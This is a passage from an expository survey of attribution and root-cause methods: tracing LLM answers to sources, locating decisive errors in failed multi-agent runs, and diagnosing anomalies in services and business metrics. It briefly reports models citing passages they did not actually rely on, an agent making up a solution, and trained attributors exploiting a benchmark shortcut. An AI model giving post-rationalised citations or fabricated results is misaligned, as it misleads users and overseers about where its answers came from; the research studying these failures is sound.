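2. Remove a random set of sources, and let $v_i$ be 1 if source $i$ is still there and 0 if it isn't.
3. Compute $p(v)$, the probability that the model now gives to the original answer.
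4. Repeat this with other random sets, and fit a linear model to the results:

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the credit for source $i$. The fitting procedure penalises non-zero weights, on the assumption that an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. A few dozen removals can therefore be enough even for a long context.

Suppose two passages both give the year a bridge opened. The left-hand side of the formula is 4 if at least one is present and 0 if both are missing, so removing either passage alone changes nothing. But over the four possible combinations, the average is 4 with a given passage and 2 without it, so each passage's weight is 2 (ignoring the penalty). If the model needed both passages, the averages would be 2 and 0, and the weights would still be 2. As with the two loan flags, the weights don't show whether one source would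 have been enough.

Measuring the effects of removing sources takes a lot of computation, mainly because the model has to run so many times. AttriBoT, by Fengyuan Liu and colleagues, reduces this by reusing stored calculations, testing groups of sources before individual ones and using a smaller model in place of the large one. Attention weights take even less computation to obtain, because the model calculates them anyway, but they show which text a head attended to and not how it used the information. A 2025 method by Cohen-Wang, Yung-Sung Chuang and Aleksander Madry therefore learns how much to rely on each attention head by fitting the heads' weights to the measured effects of removals. It can then trace new answers without removing anything, though it could be wrong about answers unlike those it learned from.

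### Citations that the model writes itself

Many systems have the model cite its sources. This takes almost no extra work, and a reader can check whether the cited passage supports the statement. But a passage can support a statement without being where the model got it, because the model may answer from what it learned in training and then cite a passage that happens to agree.

Jonas Wallat and colleagues called this post-rationalisation in 2024. In an experiment they designed to detect it, up to 57% of the citations were unfaithful in this sense. The reverse also happens, as in the Bitcoin audit, where judges based verdicts on real clauses that didn't apply. Some systems deliberately write the answer first and then search for passages to cite in support. Such a citation can help a reader verify the answer, but it can't show where the answer came from, because the passage wasn't in the prompt.

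The difference matters most when an answer is wrong. If the answer cites one document but changes only when another is removed, the second document is the one to fix.

### What is a decisive error?

A failed agent run can contain a hundred messages, and deleting them at random would mostly produce conversations that make no sense. Researchers therefore look for the step that someone would have had to correct. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, define it as follows. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tilde\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run that would have followed if agent $i$ had acted correctly at step $t$. For a failed run, that action is a decisive error if the corrected run succeeds:

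$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } Z(\tilde\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The root cause is the earliest decisive error:

$$(i^*, t^*) = \underset{(i,t)\,:\,\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1}{\arg\min}\; t$$

In one example, a search must find a place within a five-minute walk. The coordinating agent handles this constraint at step 14, the web-browsing agent overlooks it at step 16, and the violation causes trouble at step 19. Correcting any of these steps might make the run succeed. *HPFA* (2026) gives the usual reason for choosing the earliest step, which is that later errors are treated as consequences of the first. Choosing the earliest step also guarantees a single answer whenever a decisive error exists.

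*HPFA* counts a step as a root cause if replacing it could lead to success once the later steps are rerun. Which steps qualify depends on what counts as a correction. If the replacement can be any text, the first step will often qualify, because someone could write the whole solution into it.

Some runs also have no decisive error. If two independent mistakes would each have ruined the result, the run still fails when only one is corrected, just as the loan was still refused when one flag was removed. The method in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore returns sets of repairs, which distinguish corrections that are needed together from those that would each work alone. Several mistakes in one run seem to be common. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that 81% of the 143 annotated traces in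 the TRAIL collection contained more than one error, and that the average was about four.

### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark used to test most methods for finding decisive errors. It contains failure logs from 127 systems of language-model agents, with human labels for the responsible agent and the decisive step. Software assembled 126 of these systems automatically, and their logs average 8.7 steps. The other 58 logs come from a single hand-built system and average 51.6 steps.

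The best methods in the original paper identified the agent correctly 53.5% of the time and the step 14.2% of the time. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that always naming the first step is correct for 16% of the short logs, and always naming the last step is correct for 12% of the long ones. The early methods were therefore not clearly better at finding the step than rules that ignore the log's contents.

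The labels are open to dispute. Experts needed several rounds of discussion to agree on them. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) mentions a later benchmark by Yeonjun In and colleagues that allows several defensible answers for one failure. Some disagreement is about the definition of the decisive step rather than the facts. In one of Naagarajan and Streif's tests, most of the agents had given up, and the label marked the point where they did so. A language model's choice of decisive step matched 41% of the labels, and this rose to 85% when the prompt explained that giving up counted as the decisive step. Two careful people using different definitions could easily disagree as much.

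### Turning a log into a graph

Several methods from 2026 use a language model to turn the log into a graph of what depended on what, then search the graph for the error. They differ mainly in how much of the graph's form they fix in advance.

CHIEF, the method of Wang, Wu and colleagues, uses a fixed hierarchy. Guided by two solved examples of similar tasks, a language model divides the task into subtasks and checks the division against the log. Within each subtask, it summarises what each agent observed, thought, did and produced. Edges connect subtasks, agents and steps, and the edges between steps record which output became which input.

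To search this graph, CHIEF needs to judge whether each subtask went well, but the log records only that the whole run failed. The language model therefore writes a "virtual oracle" for each subtask, describing its goal, the conditions it needed, the evidence to check and what would count as success. CHIEF then works backwards from the last subtask, looking for subtasks that fall short, then for suspicious agents within them and suspicious steps by those agents. Finally, it tries to separate causes from symptoms. It blames a step that received good inputs and produced a bad output, but continues the search upstream if the inputs were already bad. When agents get stuck in a loop, CHIEF blames the planner if it kept giving the same instruction, and the executor if it kept failing when the planner tried new ones. It ignores errors that a later step repaired.

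Adaptive Influence Graphs, from Bakish and colleagues, leave more of these choices to the model. A builder reads parts of the log and decides which steps to group into one node and which nodes to connect. An edge means that a later node reused something from an earlier one, and it carries a note on what was reused and how this went wrong. A critic then checks the graph against the log for up to three rounds. A reader starts at a suspicious node and follows the edges backwards, but it may blame an earlier node only if the original log confirms the note on the edge. In runs with Anthropic's Sonnet 4, the reader answered from the graph alone in only 1.6% of cases.

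Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, are stricter about edges. Their method lists everything that looks slightly wrong in the log, then connects step $p$ to a later step $q$ only if a language model judges that $q$ would not have happened without $p$, and that $p$ was enough to bring $q$ about. From this graph, the model proposes a decisive error. A second model then searches the neighbouring steps in both directions. It writes a corrected version of the run, imagines the outcome if only the first $i$ steps had been corrected, and scores how similar that outcome is to the right answer. The credit for step $i$ is the improvement over correcting only the first $i-1$ steps:

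$$\Delta S_i = S_i - S_{i-1}$$

This is a marginal contribution in one particular order, from first step to last, whereas a Shapley value would average over all orders. If two mistakes must both be corrected, the later one gets all the credit. *DCFA* defines the decisive error in such cases as the step whose correction helps most, which may not be the earliest mistake. In one log, a web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the coordinator passed them on at step 9, and an assistant made up a solution at step 12. The method attributed the failure to step 12, which matched the human label.

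### How much does the graph help?

The table gives the percentage of Who&When logs for which each method named the right agent or step. Some methods also received the correct answer to the original task, which a developer investigating a real failure may not have.

| Method and model | Given the answer? | Short logs, agent | Short logs, step | Long logs, agent | Long logs, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
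| Raw log in one prompt, Opus 5 | No | 67.2 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 22.4 |
| CHIEF, DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 68.8 | 45.6 | 72.4 | 29.3 |
| CHIEF, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 76.8 | 52.0 | 77.6 | 29.3 |
| CHIEF, Opus 5 | No | 64.3 | 45.2 | 51.7 | 19.0 |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs, DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 65.1 | 53.2 | 60.3 | 24.1 |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs, Opus 5 | No | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |
| DCFA, DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | Yes | – | 53.2 | – | 22.4 |
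| DCFA, GPT-5 | Yes | – | 47.6 | – | 24.1 |

*DCFA* leaves out agent accuracy on purpose, because it is easy to name the right agent when there are only a few.

These results are far above the 14.2% of 2025, but much of the progress comes from better language models. Opus 5 found the right step in 46.4% of the short logs just by reading them. When Bakish and colleagues ran CHIEF's published code with the same model, it did slightly worse. Their own graphs raised the 46.4% to 55.2%, which is 11 more correct answers out of 125.

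They also measured what each part of their method adds for Opus 5 on the short logs. Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent alone raised step accuracy from 46.4% to 48.8%, and adding summaries and edges raised it to 52.0%. Letting the builder choose the shape of the graph lowered accuracy to 50.4% when a model read the result in a single prompt, but a reader that could explore the graph reached 55.2%. For the weaker DeepSeek-V3.2, grouping alone raised accuracy from 19.8% to 45.2%, so most of the benefit for that model came from a tidier layout rather than analysis of causes.

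CHIEF's parts depend more on each other. In its own tests on the short logs, step accuracy was 13.5% with the raw log, 24.6% with the graph alone, 27.0% with the graph and causal screening, 34.1% with the graph and oracles, and 52.0% with all the parts. On the long logs, the graph alone reduced agent accuracy from 50.0% to 37.9%. In *DCFA*, the second search added an average of 1.9 points on short logs and 3.5 on long ones, but increased the time per log from about 32 seconds to 300.

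Adaptive Influence Graphs put 84% of their answers for the short logs within three steps of the label. This is less impressive because these logs have at most ten steps, and a window of three steps on either side of the label can cover seven of them.

On the long logs, CHIEF and Adaptive Influence Graphs each found 17 correct steps out of 58 at best. FAMAS, an older method, found 24. It reruns the task many times and looks for steps that tend to occur in failures. It also had access to the correct answer and used about 430,000 tokens per log, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF.

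### High scores without finding the cause

None of the three graph methods reruns the system. When they assess whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure, they rely on a language model's prediction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that reading a finished transcript isn't enough to distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. Good agreement with human labels doesn't resolve this objection, because the human labelers were also reading transcripts.

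Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failures of an agent that handled customer requests for an airline and a shop. For each failure, they replayed the run's actions to see whether any had made the goal unreachable. Only 11.1% of the failures had such an action (36.4% for the airline and 2.3% for the shop). In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early, and by convention the point where it gave up was labeled as the error. As a result, always naming the last step, without reading the runs, was right for 67% to 96% of failures on three sets of runs. Their replay test is narrower than the definition of a decisive error, because a run that ended too early might well have succeeded if someone had corrected the decision to stop. But their results show that a high score can reflect where labels tend to fall.

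Benchmarks can avoid human labels by inserting a mistake into a successful run, so the error's location is known. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 labels of this kind. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that the insertion can reveal where the error is. In 310 of 311 runs of one text-game agent, the written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1.

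Models trained on these labels also scored at least 99.7%. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error. The trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while the scores of models without this training fell by at most 9. The trained models had evidently learned to detect where the reasoning stops, which would be useless for tracing a real failure.

Another benchmark, AFTraj, mixes inserted and natural failures. A simple classifier that uses only the words of the current step found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found similar shares of both, 48.1% and 54.5%. Who&When contains natural failures, and the first-step and last-step rules do poorly on it, so these particular shortcuts can't explain the results of the graph methods.

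### Correcting the step and running again

The direct way to test a suspected error is to restore the run to the moment before it, replace that step and let the agents continue. Few studies do this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders classify 41 papers on agent failures. One coder counted only one paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued with the same agent, and the other counted three. Among the methods that intervene, DoVer edits a plan or message at a saved checkpoint and resumes from there. CausalFlow replaces a step and reruns the later steps if it can, and otherwise predicts the result. Shah's method, which resamples a step, has so far been validated only on synthetic models.

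Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turned this test into a benchmark. A language model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The benchmark restores the simulated environment, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue five times. It also does the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo. If $n_{\text{new}}$ of the five continuations succeed after the replacement and $n_{\text{old}}$ after the placebo, the score in percentage points is

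$$100\times\frac{n_{\text{new}} - n_{\text{old}}}{5}$$

The placebo matters because agents sometimes avoid a mistake on a second try. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. They also removed or shortened any free text in the replacement action, so that a model couldn't write the solution into an early step.

In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and send an email about it, but the email was missing something. Nine of the 13 models that Canale and Soulis tested replaced the email at step 43. For seven of them, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one out of five for the placebo, which gives a score of +80 points. Another model changed a refund at step 42. None of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three for the placebo, so its score was −60. This diagnosis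 made things worse, even though being off by one step is nearly right by most standards. The placebo succeeded once at step 43 and three times at step 42, which also shows how noisy five continuations are.

Across 62 failures, the best model, Grok 4.7, had an average score of +51.3. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and no model succeeded on five of the failures. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 17.1 points lower when it had to choose the last step, although that shortcut works very well when answers are scored against labels.

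Canale and Soulis also tested whether agreement with a label predicts successful repairs, using the step that most other models chose as the label. GPT-6 Astra agreed with it most often, on 87% of failures, but ranked eighth in repairs. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement and repair was only 0.43, though this correlation is weak evidence about the models because their repair scores were so close. The label did carry some information, since corrections at the most popular step scored +48.1 on average, compared with +30.5 elsewhere.

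A replay can differ from the original run if the saved state is incomplete. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, then restored each one five times. The five copies always behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tools failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original run. The final outcomes had matched even before this fix, so checking outcomes alone would have missed the problem. A perfect match shows only that the replay is accurate, and the paper draws no conclusions from matching observations about whether a repair would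 work.

When a test corrects a mistaken message, it also has to restore any files or accounts that the mistake changed. Otherwise, it tests a situation that could never have occurred. These changes can greatly affect later work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the code was in a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes.

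## How is an anomaly in a running system traced to its upstream cause?

Failures in web services, supply chains and online marketplaces usually show up in numbers such as latencies, error rates or sales. Operators record these continuously, so they can compare a failure with a long history of normal behaviour, which someone diagnosing a single failed agent run often can't do. They ask about single observations, such as why a page took 240 milliseconds to load at noon, and about differences between two periods, such as why average revenue differs between this year and last. The second kind of question needs a different method because it can arise even if no single day was unusual.

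### Which service behaved unexpectedly?

*Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method for single observations that starts from a known causal graph. Each variable is a function of its parents and a noise term, which stands for everything that affects the variable but isn't in the graph. Analysts estimate these functions from normal data. If the noise is added to a function of the parents, they can then recover its value for an anomaly by subtracting the predicted value from the observed one.

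Suppose a website calls a cart service, which calls a database. Each service waits for the one it calls, so delays travel in the opposite direction to the calls. In milliseconds, the latencies of the database ($D$), cart ($C$) and website ($W$) are

$$D = 100 + N_D,\qquad C = D + 50 + N_C,\qquad W = C + 30 + N_W$$

In this invented example, the noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (SD) of 10. One day the website's alarm sounds:

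| Service | Usual latency | Observed latency | Deviation from usual | Recovered noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 100 | 130 | 3.0 SDs | 30 (3.0 SDs) |
| Cart | 150 | 195 | 3.2 SDs | 15 (1.5 SDs) |
| Website | 180 | 240 | 3.5 SDs | 15 (1.5 SDs) |

The website's latency was the most unusual when considered on its own, but it was only 15 milliseconds longer than expected given how slow the cart was. The database's latency departed most from what was expected.

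To divide the credit, Janzing and colleagues start with an anomaly score, here $S = -\log P(W \ge 240)$. The probability of a latency this high is 0.00027, so the score is 8.23. The players are the noise terms. A player is present if its noise has the recovered value and absent if its noise is drawn from the normal distribution. Its marginal contribution is the increase in the log probability of a latency of at least 240:

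| Noise terms fixed at their recovered values | Probability that $W \ge 240$ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00027 |
| Cart or website | 0.00073 |
| Cart and website | 0.0013 |
| Database | 0.017 |
| Database and one other | 0.067 |
| All three | 1 |

The Shapley values are 5.09 for the database and 1.57 each for the cart and website, which add up to 8.23. The database accounts for 62% of that total, even though the alarm sounded at the website, two steps downstream.

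Janzing and colleagues tested the underlying idea on 190 random graphs of 18 variables each. Scores that took a variable's parents into account were consistently better at finding the disturbed variables than scores that ignored the parents. They also studied a measuring station just below the point where three English rivers meet. On 16 March 2019, the flow there had an anomaly score of 9.58 by itself but only 2.39 given the flows upstream. Three days earlier, the scores had been high at all four stations even after accounting for upstream flows. Heavy rain may have been the cause. The graph didn't include rain, so its effect would have appeared as a separate anomaly at each station.

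A large noise term shows where something unexpected happened, but not what. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) points out that earlier methods don't distinguish faulty measurements from faults in the process. If the database had taken 100 milliseconds but its monitor had reported 130, the cart would have seemed 30 milliseconds too fast. An unexpected deviation followed by an opposite one downstream is therefore a reason to check the monitor. Small faults are also hard to find. In simulations, *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (2024) found that Shapley-based detection could perform poorly when the fault was smaller than the ordinary noise.

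### A faster method for larger systems

Exact Shapley values are impractical for a system with 50 services. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) replaces the subsets of noise terms with paths. The method, SIREN, starts at the anomaly's noise values and moves them step by step towards normal ones, using a procedure similar to the one some image generators use to turn random noise into pictures. At each step, it measures how sensitive the target's log probability density is to each noise term, then adds up these effects along the path. (The gradient of the log density is called the score.) SIREN also allows the amount of noise to depend on a variable's parents, as when a service's latency varies more under heavy load.

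Nguyen and colleagues say that SIREN satisfies efficiency, meaning that the credits add up to the total being attributed. However, their proof leaves out a factor that differs between variables, so the credits from their actual formula don't have to add up to that total. This matters less for ranking possible causes than for saying how much each one contributed.

They compared SIREN with other methods using NDCG, a measure that rewards putting the true causes near the top of a ranking and equals 100 for a perfect one. The first two columns average over rankings of different lengths, while the last considers only the top suspect:

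| Method | Random graphs | Online shop | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | 85.0 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Shapley values of the noise terms | 58.6 | 92.2 | 77.0 |
| Size of the noise (CIRCA) | 73.1 | 72.3 | 71.0 |
| Traversal | 51.4 | 50.4 | 62.8 |
| Largest deviation from usual | 41.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |

Traversal searches for an anomalous variable that has normal parents and is linked to the target by a chain of anomalous variables. The random graphs had 50 to 100 variables and mostly non-linear relationships. In the online shop, where delays simply added up, Shapley values did as well as SIREN.

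All of these tests used simulated data, and the researchers created the anomalies by changing noise terms, which is the kind of fault that SIREN and its closest rivals assume. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026), a thesis that evaluates 21 root-cause methods, warns that results on synthetic data may not carry over to real systems.

### Simple baselines on cloud incidents

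Benchmarks with running software give a less flattering picture. Hardt, Orchard and colleagues (2023), in *The PetShop Dataset*, injected 68 performance problems into a cloud application made of microservices (small programs that call one another) and recorded latency, requests and availability every five minutes. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, ran existing methods on this dataset and two other families of benchmarks. The table shows how often some of them ranked the true cause first in PetShop's four traffic scenarios:

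| Method | High traffic (26 cases) | Low traffic (26) | Temporal 1 (8) | Temporal 2 (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-based attribution | 31% | 15% | 13% | 25% |
| CIRCA | 27% | 39% | 50% | 63% |
| Traversal | 39% | 58% | 63% | 88% |
| Ranked correlation | 73% | 58% | 75% | 50% |
| Largest deviation from usual | 8% | 19% | 38% | 38% |

Traversal and ranked correlation are simple baselines that come with the dataset, and at least one of them had the best result in every scenario. Noise-based attribution usually did better than chance, but not well enough to guide a repair by itself. This may be because it has to apply equations learned from normal traffic to latencies far outside the normal range. *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions* (2025) suggests that traversal does well because the root cause itself deviated strongly from normal in many of these cases, so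 checking each service for anomalies was enough.

Rankings can also change with details that have nothing to do with causes. *RCAEval* (2024) contains 735 failures from three microservice systems. BARO, which ranks metrics by statistical deviation, put the right service first in 74% and 85% of cases for two of these systems, but in only 14% and 7% of cases in a second set of failures from the same systems. Hu and colleagues found that the second set included disk activity, and that BARO ranked the database's disk activity first in 158 of 180 cases, whatever the fault. A duplicated column header in some files also made CIRCA return the metrics in their original order without reporting an error. Fixing this raised CIRCA's accuracy on one system from 43% to 67%.

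The strongest results now come from language models that read the records directly. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, selected 90 cases from eight public datasets and measured how often each method's first answer was a true cause:

| Type of method | Correct first answers |
|---|---|
| Language models with simple tools or a single prompt | 65–77% |
| Published language-model agents with prescribed procedures | 16–53% |
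| Statistical and causal methods | 6–39% |
| Random ranking | 5.5% |

The best method without a language model was NSigma, which only measures how far each metric has moved from normal. The comparison included CIRCA but not the Shapley version of noise-based attribution. The language models could use logs as well as metrics, which helps explain their lead. However, they only list suspected causes and don't divide the anomaly into contributions that add up to the whole.

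### Why did the average move?

The question about two periods needs different players. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, treat each variable's causal mechanism, meaning its probability distribution given its parents, as a part that can be replaced. If $P$ marks the old mechanisms and $\tilde P$ the new ones, replacing those in a set $T$ gives the distribution

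$$P^T_X = \prod_{j\in T}\tilde P_{X_j\mid \mathrm{PA}_j}\prod_{j\notin T}P_{X_j\mid \mathrm{PA}_j}$$

The method replaces the old mechanisms one at a time and records how much the target's mean changes at each step. It uses the Shapley value so that the results don't depend on the order of replacement. The same procedure can explain a change in the median or the variance.

For example, suppose a shop raises its price from 10 to 12. Demand used to be units = 200 − 10 × price, but it has since risen to 210 − 10 × price. Sales fall from 100 units to 90, and revenue rises from 1,000 to 1,080. With only the new price, revenue would have been 12 × 80 = 960. With only the new demand, it would have been 10 × 110 = 1,100. The price change contributes −40 if it comes first and −20 if it comes second, for an average of −30. The change in demand contributes an average of +110.

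Budhathoki and colleagues also used the method to compare men and women instead of two periods, using 30,718 US census records from 1994. The mechanism that determines occupation given education accounted for most of the difference in the share earning over $50,000. Their graph contained only education, occupation and income, so the contribution attributed to this mechanism also included the effects of factors missing from the graph, such as the subject a person had studied.

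In practice, analysts have to estimate the mechanisms, and two samples from an unchanged system will give slightly different estimates. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether each mechanism changed before giving it any credit. The accuracy of the credits also depends on the model used to estimate the mechanisms. In simulations where the true relationships were linear, linear regression recovered the credits almost exactly, but the errors of a more flexible model grew with the size of the change.

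### Metric trees at Amazon

Many companies explain changes in their metrics with a metric tree, which breaks a number down by its definition. Revenue, for instance, is units sold times average price. Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, compared such trees with Budhathoki's method on Amazon's marketplace metrics. For $y = nX$, where $n$ is the number of units and $X$ is the price, their tree uses

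$$\Delta y = \Delta n\cdot X_1 + \Delta X\cdot n_0$$

with subscripts 0 and 1 for the old and new periods. It then passes each component's credit down to lower branches in proportion to their contributions, much like the rescale rule. This has a similar weakness, because if a price rise and a fall in sales cancel exactly, the tree gives both of them zero.

A tree also ignores the influence of price on sales. Zhou and colleagues propose a hybrid that adds a few such links. The hybrid credits units sold only with the difference between actual sales and the sales that the old demand rule predicts at the new price:

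| Method | Price | Units sold |
|---|---|---|
| Metric tree | +200 | −120 |
| Causal model with Shapley values | −30 | +110 |
| Hybrid | −40 | +120 |

In the invented shop, all three rows add up to the extra revenue of 80. But the tree makes it look as if the price rise helped and demand is the problem, when the opposite is true.

The methods also disagreed on real data. For one vendor, the tree and the causal model swapped the contributions of page views and conversion rate (the share of views that lead to a sale). Nobody knew the right answer, so Zhou and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data. With 100 observations per period and the correct graph, the causal model found the right causes in the right order, while the tree failed whenever one cause influenced another. With 30 observations, about a month of daily data, the causal model failed too. The hybrid and the causal model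 were both close to the truth when only one mechanism had changed, but the hybrid was closer when two had changed.

That last result is weaker than it looks, because Zhou and colleagues define the true contribution by adding causes before their effects, and the hybrid uses the same order. The Shapley value here averages over the orders in which mechanisms could change, and demand could easily have improved before the shop raised its price. This counts against their argument that the Shapley value averages over causally impossible orders. Choosing between −30 and −40 means choosing a rule, as it does with ordinary and asymmetric Shapley values.

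The hybrid's practical advantages are clearer. Amazon uses it on more than 130 metrics. One analysis took 1.6 seconds on a laptop, about 400 times faster than the causal model, and managers can check most of the arithmetic by hand.

### When the fault changes the graph

Both kinds of attribution assume that the graph stays the same. Budhathoki and colleagues state this assumption, as does *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024), which presents a later method for comparing two samples. But real faults often break links or create new ones, for example when a system redirects traffic to a backup server.

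In one of Bi and colleagues' cases, an inventory service began refusing connections from a cart service. The cart's log recorded 609 refusals, up from 43, and its successful stock lookups fell from 3,205 to none. An equation that predicts the cart's latency from the inventory's latency is useless here, because the inventory service is no longer answering. Noise-based attribution would probably find a large unexplained deviation at the cart and wrongly identify the cart as the cause. A language model that received the log lines identified the inventory service as the cause.

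Janzing and colleagues recognise that an anomaly may violate the assumed graph or equations, and suggest treating a high score as evidence against those assumptions. *Root cause analysis via difference graph discovery from linear time-series data* (2026) describes a more direct approach, looking for links that differ between normal and faulty periods. If analysts know which links appeared or disappeared, they can also draw one graph that includes the links from both periods and let a mechanism ignore a parent in the period when that link is absent. This works only if the combined graph has no cycles.

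### Missing data and simultaneous faults

If nobody monitors the true cause, the blame moves to the first monitored service downstream. Without data on the database in the latency example, the cart's noise would be 45 milliseconds, or 3.2 SDs, and the cart would get most of the blame. Missing data on a service in the middle does less harm. Without data on the cart, the database's noise would still be 30 milliseconds, and the cart's 15 milliseconds would be added to the website's noise.

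*TORAI* combines several types of data to deal with such blind spots, and its developers report much better results than earlier methods when some services are unmonitored. In Bi and colleagues' broader comparison, which excluded cases with incomplete data, it did no better than NSigma's 39%. Short records cause a different problem. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) used 30-minute windows with about 30 measurements per metric. Four standard methods for learning a causal graph from data found the right component less often than picking the largest anomalies did, even though every method was given the type of metric to examine.

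Noise-based methods can handle several faults in principle, since each fault has its own noise term. In Nguyen and colleagues' random graphs, which had one to three root causes, SIREN and its two closest competitors all scored about 83 for their top-ranked candidate. When the second and third candidates were included, the competitors' scores fell to about 60, while SIREN stayed accurate. There is much less evidence from running systems. Every PetShop case has a single root cause, Bi and colleagues excluded cases with several faults, and Gopal and Krishnan gave their language-model system the number of causes to look for.

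Feedback makes it harder to tell possible causes apart. For example, a slow database can make a website retry its requests, which slows the database further. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda, 2025) proves that in linear systems with feedback, if a disturbance is strong enough and spreads according to the system's normal equations, it can be traced to a shortlist containing the true causes and any of their parents that share a cycle with them.

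## What must be true for these explanations to be right?

Even when the credits add up, the graph may be inaccurate, the replays may be unrealistic, and readers may misinterpret the credits. We rarely know the correct credits for a real pipeline, so these problems are easiest to see in small invented systems.

### Missing arrows and hidden inputs

Suppose $X_1$ goes from 0 to 1 in this system:

$$X_2 = X_1,\qquad Y = X_1 + X_2$$

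$Y$ rises from 0 to 2. With the correct graph, Shapley Flow and the recursive Shapley value both give $X_1$ the full 2, with 1 on the direct edge and 1 through $X_2$. If the analyst omits the edge from $X_1$ to $X_2$, the two variables look like unrelated inputs that both changed, and each gets 1. The credits still add up to 2, but anyone who uses this graph to predict the effect of returning $X_1$ to 0 will expect $Y$ to fall by 1, when it falls by 2.

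An unnecessary arrow does less harm, because an arrow that the next component doesn't use gets no credit as long as the equations are right. Wang and colleagues tested a chain of four identical variables in which the model used only the last one. Their graph also had arrows from the other three straight to the model, and Shapley Flow still traced the influence along the chain. An analyst who isn't sure about an arrow is therefore usually better off drawing it. This is riskier when the equations come from data, since a fitted model could put its weight on any of the four identical variables.

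In *Dataflow graphs as complete causal graphs*, Paleyes, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue that developers can avoid missing arrows by choosing a style of software in which the graph is part of the design. In flow-based programming, which dates from the 1970s, isolated processes exchange data only through connections that developers define outside the processes, so the graph contains every input of every component. Most modern systems consist of services that call one another, and their developers have to recover the graph afterwards with tracing tools, which may miss some dependencies.

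Paleyes and colleagues tried this on a program that processes car insurance claims. They added a bug to the step that sorts claims by complexity, so that it labelled every low-value claim as simple. They then compared the data from before and after. In one run, the stream of simple claims got 47% of the total attribution score and the stream of complex claims got 29%. In a second experiment, which used a shift in the data instead of a bug, the stream of new claims got 66%.

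They also say that such a graph removes the need for assumptions about hidden common causes, which seems too strong. The diagram covers the data that processes send one another, but two processes on the same server can both slow down when memory runs short, even if they exchange no data. The diagram may also leave out an input to a component that calls an outside service. And data that looks harmless can carry influence, as in the Bitcoin audit, where the evidence contained traces of a score that the researchers had hidden from the judge.

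A graph inferred from data is even less certain. In the system above, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are always equal, so observational data can't show whether $X_1$ sets $X_2$, $X_2$ sets $X_1$ or something else sets both. The data also can't distinguish $Y = X_1 + X_2$ from $Y = 2X_1$. Analysts have to fill such gaps with background knowledge. For the nutrition survey, Wang and colleagues put age, race and sex at the start of the graph because these precede everything else, and based the remaining arrows on what they call their limited understanding. They leave open whether Shapley Flow can work with a partly known graph.

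Hidden shared inputs can lead an analyst to credit a variable that has no effect. Suppose an unrecorded variable $U$ sets both $X$ and $Y$, so that $X = U$ and $Y = U$. An analyst who sees only $X$ and $Y$ will find that $Y = X$ fits perfectly and will give $X$ all the credit, even though setting $X$ by hand would not change $Y$. Rerunning the pipeline with one such intervention would reveal the mistake, but an analyst who has only the records may never discover it.

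### Loops

Methods that pass credit along a graph need an order in which to visit the components. The proof for Shapley Flow moves the explanation boundary past one component at a time, always after that component's causes. This is impossible if two components cause each other, and a depth-first search would follow the loop between them forever.

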